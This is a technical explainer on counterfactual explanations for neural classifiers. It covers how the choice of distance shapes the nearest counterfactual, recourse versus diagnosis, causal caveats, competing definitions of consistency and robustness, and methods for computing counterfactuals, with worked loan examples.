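# Counterfactual explanations for neural classifiers: what makes them consistent, and why small input changes can break them

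## What a counterfactual explanation of a classifier is

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to differ for a classifier to put it in a different class. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into approved and refused. If an applicant who earns £30,000 is refused, a counterfactual explanation might be that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) used this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, where they proposed such statements as a way to explain automated decisions under European data protection law.

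Their reason was practical, since an applicant learns nothing from a list of weights. Even the small neural network they built as a demonstration, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, has 941 weights, and large image classifiers have millions. A counterfactual leaves out the weights and gives one fact about how the decision depends on the input. But that fact is about only one input, and two nearly identical applicants can get very different explanations from the same classifier. Explaining why that happens, and whether it is a fault, requires a precise definition of a counterfactual.

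### Scores, classes and the decision boundary

The input x is a list of numbers called features, such as income, debt and years in a job, or the brightness of each pixel in an image. We can picture x as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. A neural network is a function on that space, built in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes them through a simple non-linear function. Training sets the weights. The network outputs a score for each class, and a further rule turns the scores into a decision, commonly by choosing the class with the highest score (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024, *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*). With two classes, one score and a threshold are enough.

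The target region is the set of inputs that the classifier puts in the desired class, and the decision boundary is the surface where the decision changes. A counterfactual x' is an altered version of an original input x, and it is valid if it lies in the target region. The difference x' − x is the change recommended to a person. Its cost is the distance from x to x' under some stated measure.

A lender's classifier might compute the score 2a + b, where a is income and b is savings, each in some convenient unit, and grant a loan when the score is at least 4. An applicant at (1, 1) scores 3 and is refused. The decision boundary is the line 2a + b = 4, and the target region is that line and everything above it. A single artificial neuron could implement this rule, though a realistic network's boundary would bend.

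### The nearest counterfactual depends on the distance

The applicant has endless valid counterfactuals. The point (10, 10) is one, and it is useless as an explanation. Wachter and colleagues therefore asked for a counterfactual that changes the input as little as possible. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, state the idea as a constrained problem, which in the notation used here reads:

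minimise d(x, x') over all x', subject to h(x') = the desired class

Here h(x') is the class that the classifier gives to x', and d is the distance measure. A solution is a nearest counterfactual. The original 2017 version replaces the constraint with a penalty and minimises λ(f(x') − y')² + d(x, x'), where f is the score, y' is the target score and λ is a weight. It raises λ until f(x') is close enough to y'. This form suits the search methods used for neural networks.

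The loan applicant is one point short. By Euclidean (straight-line) distance, the shortest path to the boundary runs at right angles to it, in the direction (2, 1). A step of 0.2 times that direction adds exactly one point to the score and lands on (1.4, 1.2). If distance is instead the sum of the absolute changes, the nearest counterfactual is (1.5, 1), because raising a by one unit adds two points while raising b by one unit adds only one, so the whole change should go into a. Other distance measures give other counterfactuals.

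| Distance measure | Nearest counterfactual | Recommended change | Cost under that measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (1.4, 1.2) | a up 0.4, b up 0.2 | about 0.45 |
| Sum of absolute changes | (1.5, 1) | a up 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Largest single change | (1.33, 1.33) | a and b each up 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Sum of absolute changes, with changes in a counted three times | (1, 2) | b up 1 | 1 |

The classifier and the applicant are the same in every row. "The nearest counterfactual" is undefined until whoever builds the explanation chooses a distance measure.

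Wachter and colleagues encountered this problem with a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, law school entrance exam (LSAT) score and race. They asked what would bring each student's predicted score to the average. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. Under plain squared Euclidean distance, with race restricted to the values in the data, the counterfactual was a grade-point average of 8.4, far outside the range of real grades, and an LSAT score of 20.6. Grade averages span only a few points and exam scores span dozens, so even a very large change in grades added little to the distance. When they scaled each feature by its spread in the data, the counterfactual became a grade-point average of 2.9 and an LSAT score of 34.1. Their preferred measure is the sum of absolute changes, each divided by the feature's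 median absolute deviation (the median gap between a value and the feature's median). It left the grade-point average unchanged and moved the LSAT score to 34.9. This kind of distance tends to change few features, which keeps the explanation to the applicant short.

Scaling by the data removes the absurd answers, but the choice of scale still isn't neutral. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, imagine two competing lenders with different data. After scaling, a year in the job counts as much as $5,000 of income at one lender and $10,000 at the other. The two might explain a refusal differently for reasons unrelated to the applicant. In the loan example, the advice also changes with the scale, from "earn more" to "save more" once a unit of a counts for more than twice a unit of b. Barocas and colleagues would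 rather base the scale on the money, effort or time that a change takes. That seems right for advice, though the lender seldom knows these amounts, and they vary from person to person.

### Understanding, recourse and auditing

What counts as a good distance depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer or a curious applicant may want to understand the model by learning what the decision depended on. In *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, de Aguas and Jullum (2026) call explanations of this kind diagnostic. They identify which circumstances would have had to differ, whether or not anyone could change them, so "If you had been ten years older" is a good answer.

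Recourse is a person's practical ability to obtain a different decision by changing their input. An explainer meant to provide it has to rule out changes that nobody can make and should prefer those that are easy for the particular applicant. Barocas and colleagues compare counterfactuals with the notices that US credit law requires, which list the principal reasons for a refusal but often not how much would have to change. Such a notice works more like a justification, while a counterfactual works more like guidance. But an explanation that selects the easiest changes might conceal that the decision depended largely on something like race, and leave the applicant believing that the outcome had been within their control.

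An auditor looks for those dependencies. In the law school data, the final counterfactuals for the two Black students shown changed their race to white as well as raising their exam scores. This is evidence that the network's prediction depended on race, because under distances of this kind an unnecessary change adds distance, and a nearest counterfactual would leave it out. But a feature that the counterfactual leaves unchanged may still affect the prediction. The counterfactuals for the white students left race unchanged, although they came from the same network. In the loan example, the counterfactual (1.5, 1) leaves savings unchanged, yet raising savings from 1 to 2 would also secure the loan. Wachter and colleagues make this point too, and think that large-scale statistical analysis is better for finding systematic bias.

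### Nearest possible worlds

The language of nearness comes from philosophy. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed an account of counterfactuals that uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. On their account, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when C holds in the worlds most similar to the actual one among those where A is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the account with a selection function, which takes a world and a proposition and returns the most similar worlds where the proposition is true. This closely matches the classifier setting, where the input x corresponds to the actual world, "the classifier grants the loan" is the proposition, the target region is the set of worlds where it holds, and d measures dissimilarity.

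Lewis held that the relevant kind of similarity depends on the context and the speaker's purposes, much as the choice of d depends on the use. Stalnaker held that there is always a single most similar world, while Lewis allowed ties. The loan example produces a tie if d weights a change in a exactly twice as heavily as the same change in b, since every point on the segment from (1.5, 1) to (1, 2) is then equally far from the original input. Lewis also doubted that there must be a most similar world. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* retells, we imagine that a one-inch line is longer than an inch. For any extra length we pick, a smaller extra length would be closer to the truth. A lender who required a score of *more than* 4 would create the same difficulty, because there would always be a closer valid counterfactual between any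 given one and the boundary. In practice, requiring the score to exceed 4 by at least a small fixed margin solves this.

Lewis left similarity abstract and treated each world as an unanalysed whole, a feature of his semantics that *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) contrasts with its own. An explainer, however, needs a formula for measuring similarity between lists of numbers.

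### Changing a feature is not intervening on a cause

Unlike a world, a list of numbers also contains no causal relations. The counterfactual (1.5, 1) shows that the classifier would grant the loan given those two numbers, but not whether an applicant who increases their income will end up with them.

Karimi and colleagues give the example of a lender who approves applicants when their salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. A search over features finds that raising the salary to $100,000 or the balance to $30,000 would be enough. But suppose people in this position save 30 per cent of their salary. Raising the salary to $85,000 then adds $3,000 to the balance, which counts five times, so the applicant qualifies. The search recommends a salary rise two and a half times larger than necessary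 because it ignores the effect of salary on savings.

A counterfactual can also recommend too small a change. Suppose that, for the applicant at (1, 1), taking a better-paid job means moving to a more expensive city, and savings drop by one unit for each unit of income gained. If the applicant follows the advice and raises a to 1.5, they end up at (1.5, 0.5) with a score of 3.5 and are refused again. Barocas and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which a new job raises income but resets the length of employment, another feature in the model. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features that a counterfactual changes will in general produce that counterfactual only if those features have no effects on other features. Better advice requires knowing the causal relations, and *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020)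 proves that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations that link the features.

*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) distinguishes two ways to put causes back into a counterfactual. An interventional counterfactual, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl made precise, keeps the background conditions and overrides one causal law. A backtracking counterfactual keeps all the laws and supposes different background conditions. Suppose an applicant's savings depend on income, and we ask what would be different if the savings were higher. Under an intervention, somebody gives the applicant money and income stays the same. Under backtracking, the higher savings may mean that income was higher in the first place. The 2017 method keeps every feature that the explanation doesn't mention at its actual value, which is neither intervention nor backtracking.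 De Aguas and Jullum match intervention to recourse and backtracking to diagnosis.

Wachter and colleagues left causal models out on purpose. They argued that accurate ones are hard to build and hard to explain to a lay person, and that counterfactuals can help people spot errors in their own records, where treating the features as independent is sensible. This argument holds for checking records and for describing the classifier, since evaluating the classifier at (1.5, 1) takes no knowledge of how income affects savings. But it fails for recourse, as the second refusal above illustrates.

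### The explainer as a function of the input

An explainer is a procedure that produces counterfactuals. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, define it as a function that takes a classifier and an input and returns a possibly empty set of counterfactuals. They observe that existing explainers differ in how they define "closest". Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, treat the explainer as a function of the input and the desired class. If the classifier, the desired class and the distance are fixed, only the input x varies, and we can write E(x) for its counterfactual. Consistency between similar inputs then depends on how E(x) changes with x.

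For the loan rule, let s = 4 − 2a − b be a refused applicant's shortfall. Euclidean distance gives E(a, b) = (a + 0.4s, b + 0.2s), and the sum of absolute changes gives E(a, b) = (a + 0.5s, b). A second applicant at (1.1, 1) is 0.1 away from the first and has a shortfall of 0.8. By Euclidean distance, this applicant's counterfactual is (1.42, 1.16), about 0.045 from the first applicant's. By the sum of absolute changes, both applicants have the same counterfactual, (1.5, 1).

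E behaves this well in large part because the boundary is straight and no counterfactuals tie for closest. When several do tie, E is a function only if the explainer has a rule for choosing among them. Artelt and colleagues add that a numerical search can stop at different local optima, which are better than the points around them but not the best overall, so the rule may simply be to take whichever one the algorithm finds first. If the boundary bends, the nearest parts of it may also lie in opposite directions for two applicants 0.1 apart.

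## What it can mean for a counterfactual to be consistent

Researchers use "consistent", "stable" and "robust" for several properties of counterfactuals. One is that similar applicants get similar counterfactuals, which fails when two applicants 0.1 apart get counterfactuals in opposite directions. Others concern a single applicant, whose counterfactual may stop working because the lender has retrained its model or because the applicant ended up a few pounds short of the advised income.

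Jiang and colleagues searched for papers using any of the three words and sorted the 35 methods they found by what changes.

| Property | Name in the survey | What changes | What has to stay the same | Methods found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input consistency | Robustness against input changes | The input x | The counterfactual, approximately | 5 |
| Retraining consistency | Robustness against model changes | The model, slightly | The class of x' | 18 |
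| Agreement between rival models | Robustness against model multiplicity | Which of several equally accurate models decides | The class of x' | 3 |
| Execution tolerance | Robustness against noisy execution | The counterfactual x', slightly | The class of x' | 9 |

Input consistency compares two outputs of the explainer. The other properties concern whether a single counterfactual still gets the desired class after the change. Retraining consistency requires h'(x') = h(x') for every slightly different classifier h', and execution tolerance requires h(x' + σ) = h(x') for every small error σ. Such errors are hard to avoid. In Jiang and colleagues' example, the advice is to raise a salary by £5,342.04, and few people can arrange an increase of exactly that amount.

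Model multiplicity means that training on one task can produce many models that are almost equally accurate but disagree about individual people. A counterfactual computed on one model may fail on another. This resembles a model change, but it can happen without a shift in the data, and the models can have different architectures. The models may also disagree about the original decision. If five of a lender's ten models would refuse an applicant and five would not, the lender has to settle the decision before anyone can say which class the counterfactual should be in.

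Titles are a poor guide to which property a paper studies. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, call a counterfactual consistent when a second network gives it the same class as the network that produced it. Their networks differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights, or in a single training example. This is retraining consistency, which doesn't concern similar inputs. *ElliCE* (2026), a method for finding counterfactuals that hold for many well-fitting models at once, also uses "consistent" in this sense. Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, do study similar inputs, but call the property "input robustness". They contrast it with "model robustness", their term for robustness to small changes in the counterfactual itself, which is execution tolerance.

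Even a single row of the table covers several properties. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, distinguish eight kinds of model change: a new random seed, resampled training data, deleted data, added data, altered labels, different training settings, a different architecture, and small random changes to the weights. In their experiments, the small weight changes altered about 1 per cent of the model's predictions on test data, while retraining on resampled data altered about 5 per cent. Researchers had previously tested their methods against changes of their own choosing, so their published scores are not comparable.

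### One property can hold while another fails

Under the loan rule, twice income plus savings must reach 4. For the applicant at (1, 1), the nearest counterfactual by Euclidean distance is (1.4, 1.2). Similar applicants get similar counterfactuals, so input consistency holds. But (1.4, 1.2) lies exactly on the boundary, so the lender will refuse the applicant again if their income falls 0.01 short of 1.4 or if retraining raises the threshold from 4 to 4.01.

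A safety margin helps with both. The point (1.58, 1.29) lies about 0.2 beyond the boundary, so no error smaller than that can lead to refusal. If the errors in income and savings are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 2.3 per cent of attempts to reach this point end in refusal, compared with 50 per cent for (1.4, 1.2). The two usual measures of execution tolerance are the size of the smallest error that invalidates the counterfactual, here about 0.2, and the invalidation rate, the share of errors that invalidate it, here about 2.3 per cent. Black and colleagues use "invalidation rate" for the share of retrained models that invalidate a counterfactual.

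An explainer could give (4, 1) to every refused applicant whose income is at least as large as their savings, and (1, 4) to every other refused applicant. Both points lie at least 0.89 from the boundary, so the explainer has execution tolerance. It also has retraining consistency for modest changes, because both points stay valid if each weight and the threshold change by up to 0.1. But it lacks input consistency, because the almost identical applicants at (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) get counterfactuals 4.2 apart.

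A counterfactual can also have execution tolerance without retraining consistency. *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) gives a construction with a linear classifier that uses only the second of two features and requires it to be at least 1. The counterfactual (20, 1.1) then tolerates any error up to 0.1. If retraining moves the first feature's weight from 0 to −0.01, the counterfactual's score falls from 1.1 to 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, and the classifier rejects it. (As printed, the construction would set the first feature to 5 in this case, which leaves the score at 1.05, still high enough. Any value above 10 leads to rejection, and this example uses 20.) The weight change is tiny, but the feature's large value multiplies its effect on the score. With a large enough value, one can build such a case for any degree of execution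 tolerance and any size of weight change.

### Two measures of input consistency

Artelt and colleagues measure what they call local instability. They perturb the input at random, compute a counterfactual for the perturbed copy, and take the average distance between this counterfactual and the original one:

local instability at x = average of dist(E(x), E(x + δ)) over random perturbations δ

Here dist is any chosen distance between counterfactuals. For δ they use normally distributed noise, uniform noise within fixed limits, or masking, which sets some features to zero. If the perturbation moves the input across the decision boundary, they ask for a counterfactual in the opposite class. The average can therefore include pairs of people who received different decisions, whereas input consistency as Jiang and colleagues define it concerns only people who received the same decision.

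Leofante and Potyka give a guarantee in place of an average. An explainer is (ε, k)-robust if, for all inputs x₁ and x₂ in the same class and less than ε apart,

dist(E(x₁), E(x₂)) ≤ k · dist(x₁, x₂)

The number k limits how much the explainer can magnify a small difference between inputs, so it acts as a Lipschitz constant for nearby pairs. If k = 2, two applicants 0.1 apart get counterfactuals at most 0.2 apart.

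Their definition also covers explainers that return several counterfactuals, which requires a distance between sets. For each counterfactual in one set, they find the distance to the closest one in the other set, and they keep the largest of these distances. They then do the same in the other direction and average the two results. Suppose one applicant gets only (1.5, 1), while a neighbour gets both (1.5, 1) and (1, 2). Using the sum of absolute changes, the largest distance is 0 from the applicant's set to the neighbour's and 1.5 in the other direction, so the sets are 0.75 apart. When each set holds a single point, this is the ordinary distance between the two points.

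The two measures can give very different results for the explainer that chooses between (4, 1) and (1, 4). Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each feature. For an applicant at (0.5, 1), the noise almost never makes income exceed savings, so the local instability is below 0.001. For an applicant at (1, 1), the noise switches the counterfactual about half the time, and the local instability is about 2.1. The explainer isn't (ε, k)-robust for any ε and k, because two applicants on either side of the line a = b can be arbitrarily close while their counterfactuals remain 4.2 apart. An average of local instability over a sample of applicants could easily miss the few who are near that line. The robustness guarantee has the opposite weakness, since it fails completely even if no real applicant is ever near the line. Some curved boundaries cause the same failure in explainers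 that always return the nearest counterfactual.

### Comparing counterfactuals or comparing recommended changes

Both measures compare counterfactuals, but an applicant acts on the recommended change. Comparing recommended changes instead of counterfactuals can reverse the conclusion about whether an explainer is consistent.

Artelt and colleagues calculate local instability exactly for a linear classifier, h(x) = sign(w·x). Here w is a list of weights, scaled to have length 1, and w·x is the weighted sum of the features. The nearest counterfactual by Euclidean distance is the point where a perpendicular from x meets the boundary:

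E(x) = x − (w·x)w

Adding noise δ to the input shifts this counterfactual by

E(x + δ) − E(x) = δ − (w·δ)w

The counterfactual shifts by the noise δ minus its component w·δ at right angles to the boundary. By Pythagoras, the squared length of this shift is ‖δ‖² − (w·δ)². Let d be the number of features, and let the noise in each be independent and normal with variance 1. Then ‖δ‖² is d on average and (w·δ)² is 1 on average, so the expected squared shift is d − 1. Artelt and colleagues call this a "curse of dimensionality", because instability grows with the number of features, and add that it applies if the data really do vary in that many directions.

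The recommended change is E(x) − x = −(w·x)w. The noise shifts it by −(w·δ)w, which has an expected squared length of 1 regardless of the number of features. With 100 features, the expected squared shift is 99 for the counterfactual and 1 for the recommended change, because the counterfactual moves only with the noise parallel to the boundary and the recommended change only with the noise perpendicular to it.

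The figure of 99 is also less alarming when compared with the noise. Each extra feature adds its own noise, so the expected squared shift of the input is 100. The counterfactual never moves further than the input did, because ‖δ‖² − (w·δ)² can never exceed ‖δ‖². In Leofante and Potyka's terms, the explainer satisfies their condition with k = 1. If we keep the total noise fixed as features are added, so that the expected squared shift of the input is always 1, then with 100 features the expected squared shift is 0.99 for the counterfactual and 0.01 for the recommended change. The recommended change then becomes more consistent as the number of features grows. So in this case, what Artelt and colleagues call a curse is mostly the original difference between two dissimilar people, which remains in their counterfactuals.

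Their experiments fit this reading. They added the same unit noise to three standard data sets, on wines (13 features), breast cancer (30) and handwritten digits (64). This noise changes each feature by about 0.8 on average, so it moves an input by about 10, 24 and 51 respectively, measured as the sum of absolute changes. Across three types of classifier, the median distance between the nearest counterfactuals was 9 to 10 for the wines, 23 to 24 for breast cancer and 54 to 58 for the digits. The counterfactuals moved about as far as the inputs had, or slightly further.

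The guarantee that a counterfactual moves no further than its input does when the input changes depends on Euclidean distance. If distance is instead the sum of absolute changes, then under the loan rule the applicant at (1, 1) gets the counterfactual (1.5, 1), and an applicant at (1, 1.1) gets (1.45, 1.1). The inputs are 0.1 apart but the counterfactuals are 0.15 apart, even though the boundary is still a straight line.

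Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, define robustness as requiring the recommended change to be a continuous function of the input, meaning that it never jumps. They note that this is possible for linear classifiers. The recommended change is E(x) − x, and x itself varies smoothly, so the recommended change jumps exactly when the counterfactual E(x) does. Whether we compare recommended changes or counterfactuals therefore matters only for gradual drift, which is the only kind of variation in the linear calculation.

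A third comparison is whether the change recommended to one person would also work for similar people. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a bank that advises a loan applicant to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She may assume that people with similar ages, incomes and balances would also get the loan if they added about $10,000. The formal version, which Günther and colleagues call "stability around the input", requires a box around x in which the classifier rejects every input but accepts each one after the same change x' − x.

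This condition is closer to execution tolerance than to input consistency, despite how it sounds. If we add x' − x to every point in a box around x, we get a box of the same size around x'. The condition therefore holds when the classifier accepts everything close to x' and refuses everything close to x, so we can check it without running the explainer on any neighbour. Under the loan rule, the change from (1, 1) to (1.4, 1.2) fails the condition, because the same change gives the neighbour (0.99, 1) a score of only 3.98. Yet that neighbour's own nearest counterfactual is less than 0.005 from (1.4, 1.2).

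The distance from an input to its nearest counterfactual is consistent for every classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. Leofante and Potyka prove that for two inputs in the same class, this distance differs by at most the distance between the inputs. This is because any counterfactual that is valid for one applicant is also valid for another in the same class, who can reach it by moving to the first applicant's position and then making the change recommended there. Two such applicants who are 0.1 apart may have nearest counterfactuals that are far from each other, but their distances to those counterfactuals differ by at most 0.1.

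### The same counterfactual for everyone

Suppose an explainer returns (2, 2) to every applicant refused under the loan rule. This point scores 6, so it is always valid. The explainer has zero local instability for applicants who receive the same decision and is (ε, 0)-robust for every ε. The point lies 0.89 from the boundary, so it also stays valid under small errors in execution and modest retraining.

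An applicant with an income of 1.9 and savings of 0.1 has a score of 3.9, and would get the loan with only 0.05 more income. The explainer recommends raising income by 0.1 and savings by 1.9. The sum of these absolute changes is 2.0, which is 40 times the change needed. The applicant also doesn't learn how close the decision was, because the explainer never takes their current income and savings into account.

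*Unifying Perspectives* (2024) describes the opposite kind of explainer, which produces global counterfactual explanations by adding the same fixed set of changes to every input. "Raise your income by 2" would secure a loan for every applicant whose score is at least 0, but it is excessive for the applicant who needs an increase of only 0.05. The table compares both explainers with the nearest counterfactual of a linear classifier, using 100 features and the same unit noise as before.

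| What the explainer returns | Expected squared shift of the counterfactual | Expected squared shift of the recommended change |
|---|---|---|
| The nearest counterfactual | 99 | 1 |
| The same point for everyone | 0 | 100 |
| The same change for everyone | 100 | 0 |

An explainer that ignores the input can therefore get a perfect score in either column, so consistency cannot be the only aim, whichever comparison we choose.

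Shared explanations do have uses. A lender could publish the rule "anyone with an income of 2 and savings of 2 will get a loan", and applicants far below the boundary might find it helpful. Warren and Keane (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, tested explanations that each cover a group of similar cases, and found that they modestly improved people's understanding of an AI system. The constant explainer, by contrast, goes wrong because it gives the same answer to people in very different positions.

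Leofante and Potyka consider explainers whose counterfactuals are farther from the input than the nearest counterfactual by at most a fixed tolerance. For the applicant at (1.9, 0.1), the nearest counterfactual is 0.045 away in Euclidean distance and the point (2, 2) is 1.9 away, so a small tolerance excludes (2, 2). Such an explainer has to choose from the part of the target region closest to each applicant, so the shape of the decision boundary limits how consistent its answers can be.

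## How counterfactuals are computed for neural networks

The loan rule's boundary is a straight line, so a little algebra gives the nearest counterfactual. A neural network's boundary has no such formula, so an explainer has to search. Validity is easy to check by running the classifier once more on x'. It is harder to guarantee that the search finds a valid counterfactual for every input, that no closer one exists, or that the result is plausible, meaning that it resembles real data of the desired class. None of the methods below guarantees all three.

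### Following the gradient

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on fixed examples. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input instead, with the same optimisation software. Their objective is the penalised one from earlier, λ(f(x') − y')² + d(x, x'), in which λ sets how much missing the target score y' matters compared with distance. The search has five steps:

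1. Choose a random starting point x'.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective, which is the direction in which small changes to x' raise it fastest.
3. Move x' a small step the opposite way, and repeat until the objective stops falling.
4. If f(x') is still too far from y', increase λ and search again.
5. Repeat from other random starting points and keep the best result.

The loan example shows why λ needs tuning. Suppose the distance is the sum of absolute changes and the target score is 4. For the applicant at (1, 1), if λ is above 0.25, the objective is lowest at an income of 1.5 − 1/(8λ), with savings unchanged. The score at that point is 3.75 with λ = 1 and 3.975 with λ = 10. If λ is 0.25 or below, the lowest point is (1, 1) itself, so the search returns no change. No finite λ gets the score to 4, because the squared penalty is almost flat near the target, while each extra unit of distance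 adds the same amount to the objective. The search therefore has to accept a score close enough to the target or aim slightly past the boundary. When Wachter and colleagues looked for changes that would give three women a diabetes risk score of 0.5, the counterfactuals they printed had scores of 0.51.

Choosing a huge λ doesn't work well either, because the distance then has little influence on the search. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, tested a similar objective on images of handwritten digits. When the weight on the prediction was too small, the distance term cancelled every change, and when it was too large, the changes were no longer confined to a few pixels. Finding a good range took up most of the search, which averaged 13 seconds and about 5,200 steps per image.

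Gradient search may find no counterfactual, or one that is farther from the input than necessary, because its random starting point determines which local optimum it reaches. Wachter and colleagues suggest presenting the different optima as alternative explanations.

Categorical features cause a separate problem because the search treats every feature as continuous. The law school data code race as 0 or 1, but an unrestricted search returned 0.9 for one student and −1.0 for another. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran one search for each permitted value and kept the closest result. This is manageable for one feature with two values but takes a lot of computation for many categorical features.

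### Several counterfactuals at once

Random restarts give variety only by luck. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, made it part of the objective. Their method, DiCE, searches for k counterfactuals x'₁, …, x'ₖ together and minimises:

average loss(f(x'ᵢ), y') + λ₁ · average dist(x, x'ᵢ) − λ₂ · det(K)

K is a matrix whose entries, 1/(1 + dist(x'ᵢ, x'ⱼ)), measure how similar each pair of counterfactuals is. Its determinant, det(K), is zero when two of the counterfactuals coincide and approaches 1 as they all move far apart. For two counterfactuals with similarity s, the determinant equals 1 − s². The absolute differences between the loan counterfactuals (1.5, 1) and (1, 2) sum to 1.5, so s = 0.4 and the determinant is 0.84.

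DiCE also uses a different loss, max(0, 1 − r), where r is the network's raw output in favour of the desired class, before conversion to a probability. At the decision boundary r is 0, and the penalty disappears once r reaches 1, a probability of about 0.73. The loss therefore stops pushing x' once it has a safety margin, whereas a squared penalty that aims for a probability of 1 keeps pushing x' deeper into the target region long after it has become valid.

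The search starts from random points and runs for at most 5,000 steps. A clean-up stage then resets slightly changed continuous features to their original values, one at a time, as long as the counterfactual's predicted class stays the same. Mothilal and colleagues fix λ₁ at 0.5 and λ₂ at 1 for everyone because they think using different settings to produce different people's explanations would be a problem.

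Nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid in tests on data about income, loans, credit risk and bail, even when it generated ten at a time. Independent random starts did much worse on the bail data, which have only one continuous feature, and most of the counterfactuals in a set of ten were duplicates or invalid. Because DiCE also seeks variety, its counterfactuals lie further from the input than those of methods that minimise distance alone.

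### Exact search

A gradient search may miss the nearest counterfactual, whereas exact methods can prove that no closer one exists. These methods apply to networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that compute a weighted sum z and output z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we fix which neurons are on (z > 0), the network is a linear function, and finding its nearest counterfactual is easy. But even 20 neurons allow up to 2²⁰ on-off patterns, about a million.

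Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, write the whole problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a variable δ, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, four constraints tie the neuron's output ẑ to z:

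ẑ ≥ 0,  ẑ ≥ z,  ẑ ≤ u·δ,  ẑ ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

When δ = 1, the second and fourth constraints force ẑ = z. When δ = 0, the first and third force ẑ = 0. Further constraints require the desired class and rule out impossible inputs, such as a person with two marital statuses. A solver then minimises the distance. It splits the problem into branches by fixing values of δ, and discards any branch where it can prove that no counterfactual is closer than the best one found so far.

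The speed depends heavily on how tight the limits l and u are. Suppose a neuron computes z = a − 2, where a is income. If a ranges from 0 to 10, the neuron may be on or off. But if we look only within 0.5 of an applicant whose income is 1, z is at most −0.5, so the neuron is always off and needs no δ. One of Mohammadi and colleagues' algorithms therefore searches within a small distance of the input first, and doubles the distance until it finds a counterfactual. It then narrows down the distance to the nearest one by repeatedly halving the last interval.

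In theory, this method finds a valid counterfactual whenever one exists, and its distance from the original input is within a chosen tolerance of the minimum. The guarantee depends on the distance measure and the constraints, and even the closest counterfactual may look nothing like real data.

The computing time for exact search can grow exponentially with the size of the network. MACE, an earlier exact method, used a general-purpose logic solver that might never finish on a network with 20 neurons. On networks of that size, mixed-integer search was faster than DiCE and found closer counterfactuals. DiCE also found none for 2 of the 500 people in the census income data. But DiCE scaled better to larger networks, where numerical errors in the solver caused the "exact" methods to miss some counterfactuals and return others that were too far away.

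Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, estimate that better algorithms and hardware have together improved solvers by a factor of between a thousand and a million since the early 2000s. They also point out that exact answers on small problems can be used to measure how far a quicker method falls short.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a mixed-integer solver to find a counterfactual in which every changed feature is necessary. The algorithm first allows all features to change. It then fixes each one in turn at its original value, unless the solver proves that doing so would leave no way to reach a different class. The paper compares this algorithm with three other methods on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, using networks with 24 hidden neurons. One of the three, Growing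 Spheres, tries random points at increasing distances from the input until one falls in another class.

| Method | Inputs with a valid counterfactual | Features changed (mean) | Time (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' gradient search | 89.4% | 20.1 | 4.2 s |
| Growing Spheres | 98.3% | 9.8 | 27.6 s |
| DiCE | 100% | 2.1 | 0.4 s |
| Mixed-integer search | 100% | 2.1 | 0.3 s |

The times are only roughly comparable, because DiCE and the gradient search need a target class and had to run once for each alternative class. The gradient search changed 20 features on average, although Wachter and colleagues chose their distance measure to keep changes few. This is probably because small numerical steps rarely return a feature to exactly its original value. The mixed-integer search didn't always find the smallest set of changes, and DiCE changed fewer features in a fifth of cases.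 Every change in its set is necessary given the others, but checking the features in another order might have given a smaller set.

Ignatiev and colleagues also compute a set of unchanged features that guarantee the new class as long as they keep their values. This set averaged about 21 features, so advice to change two features can depend on twenty others staying the same.

### Staying close to real data

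A counterfactual close to the original input may have an unusual combination of features. Van Looveren and Klaise describe a house that a model values at under £500,000. Adding only bedrooms might raise the valuation above that figure, but the house would then have as many bedrooms as an expensive home and the floor area of a cheap one.

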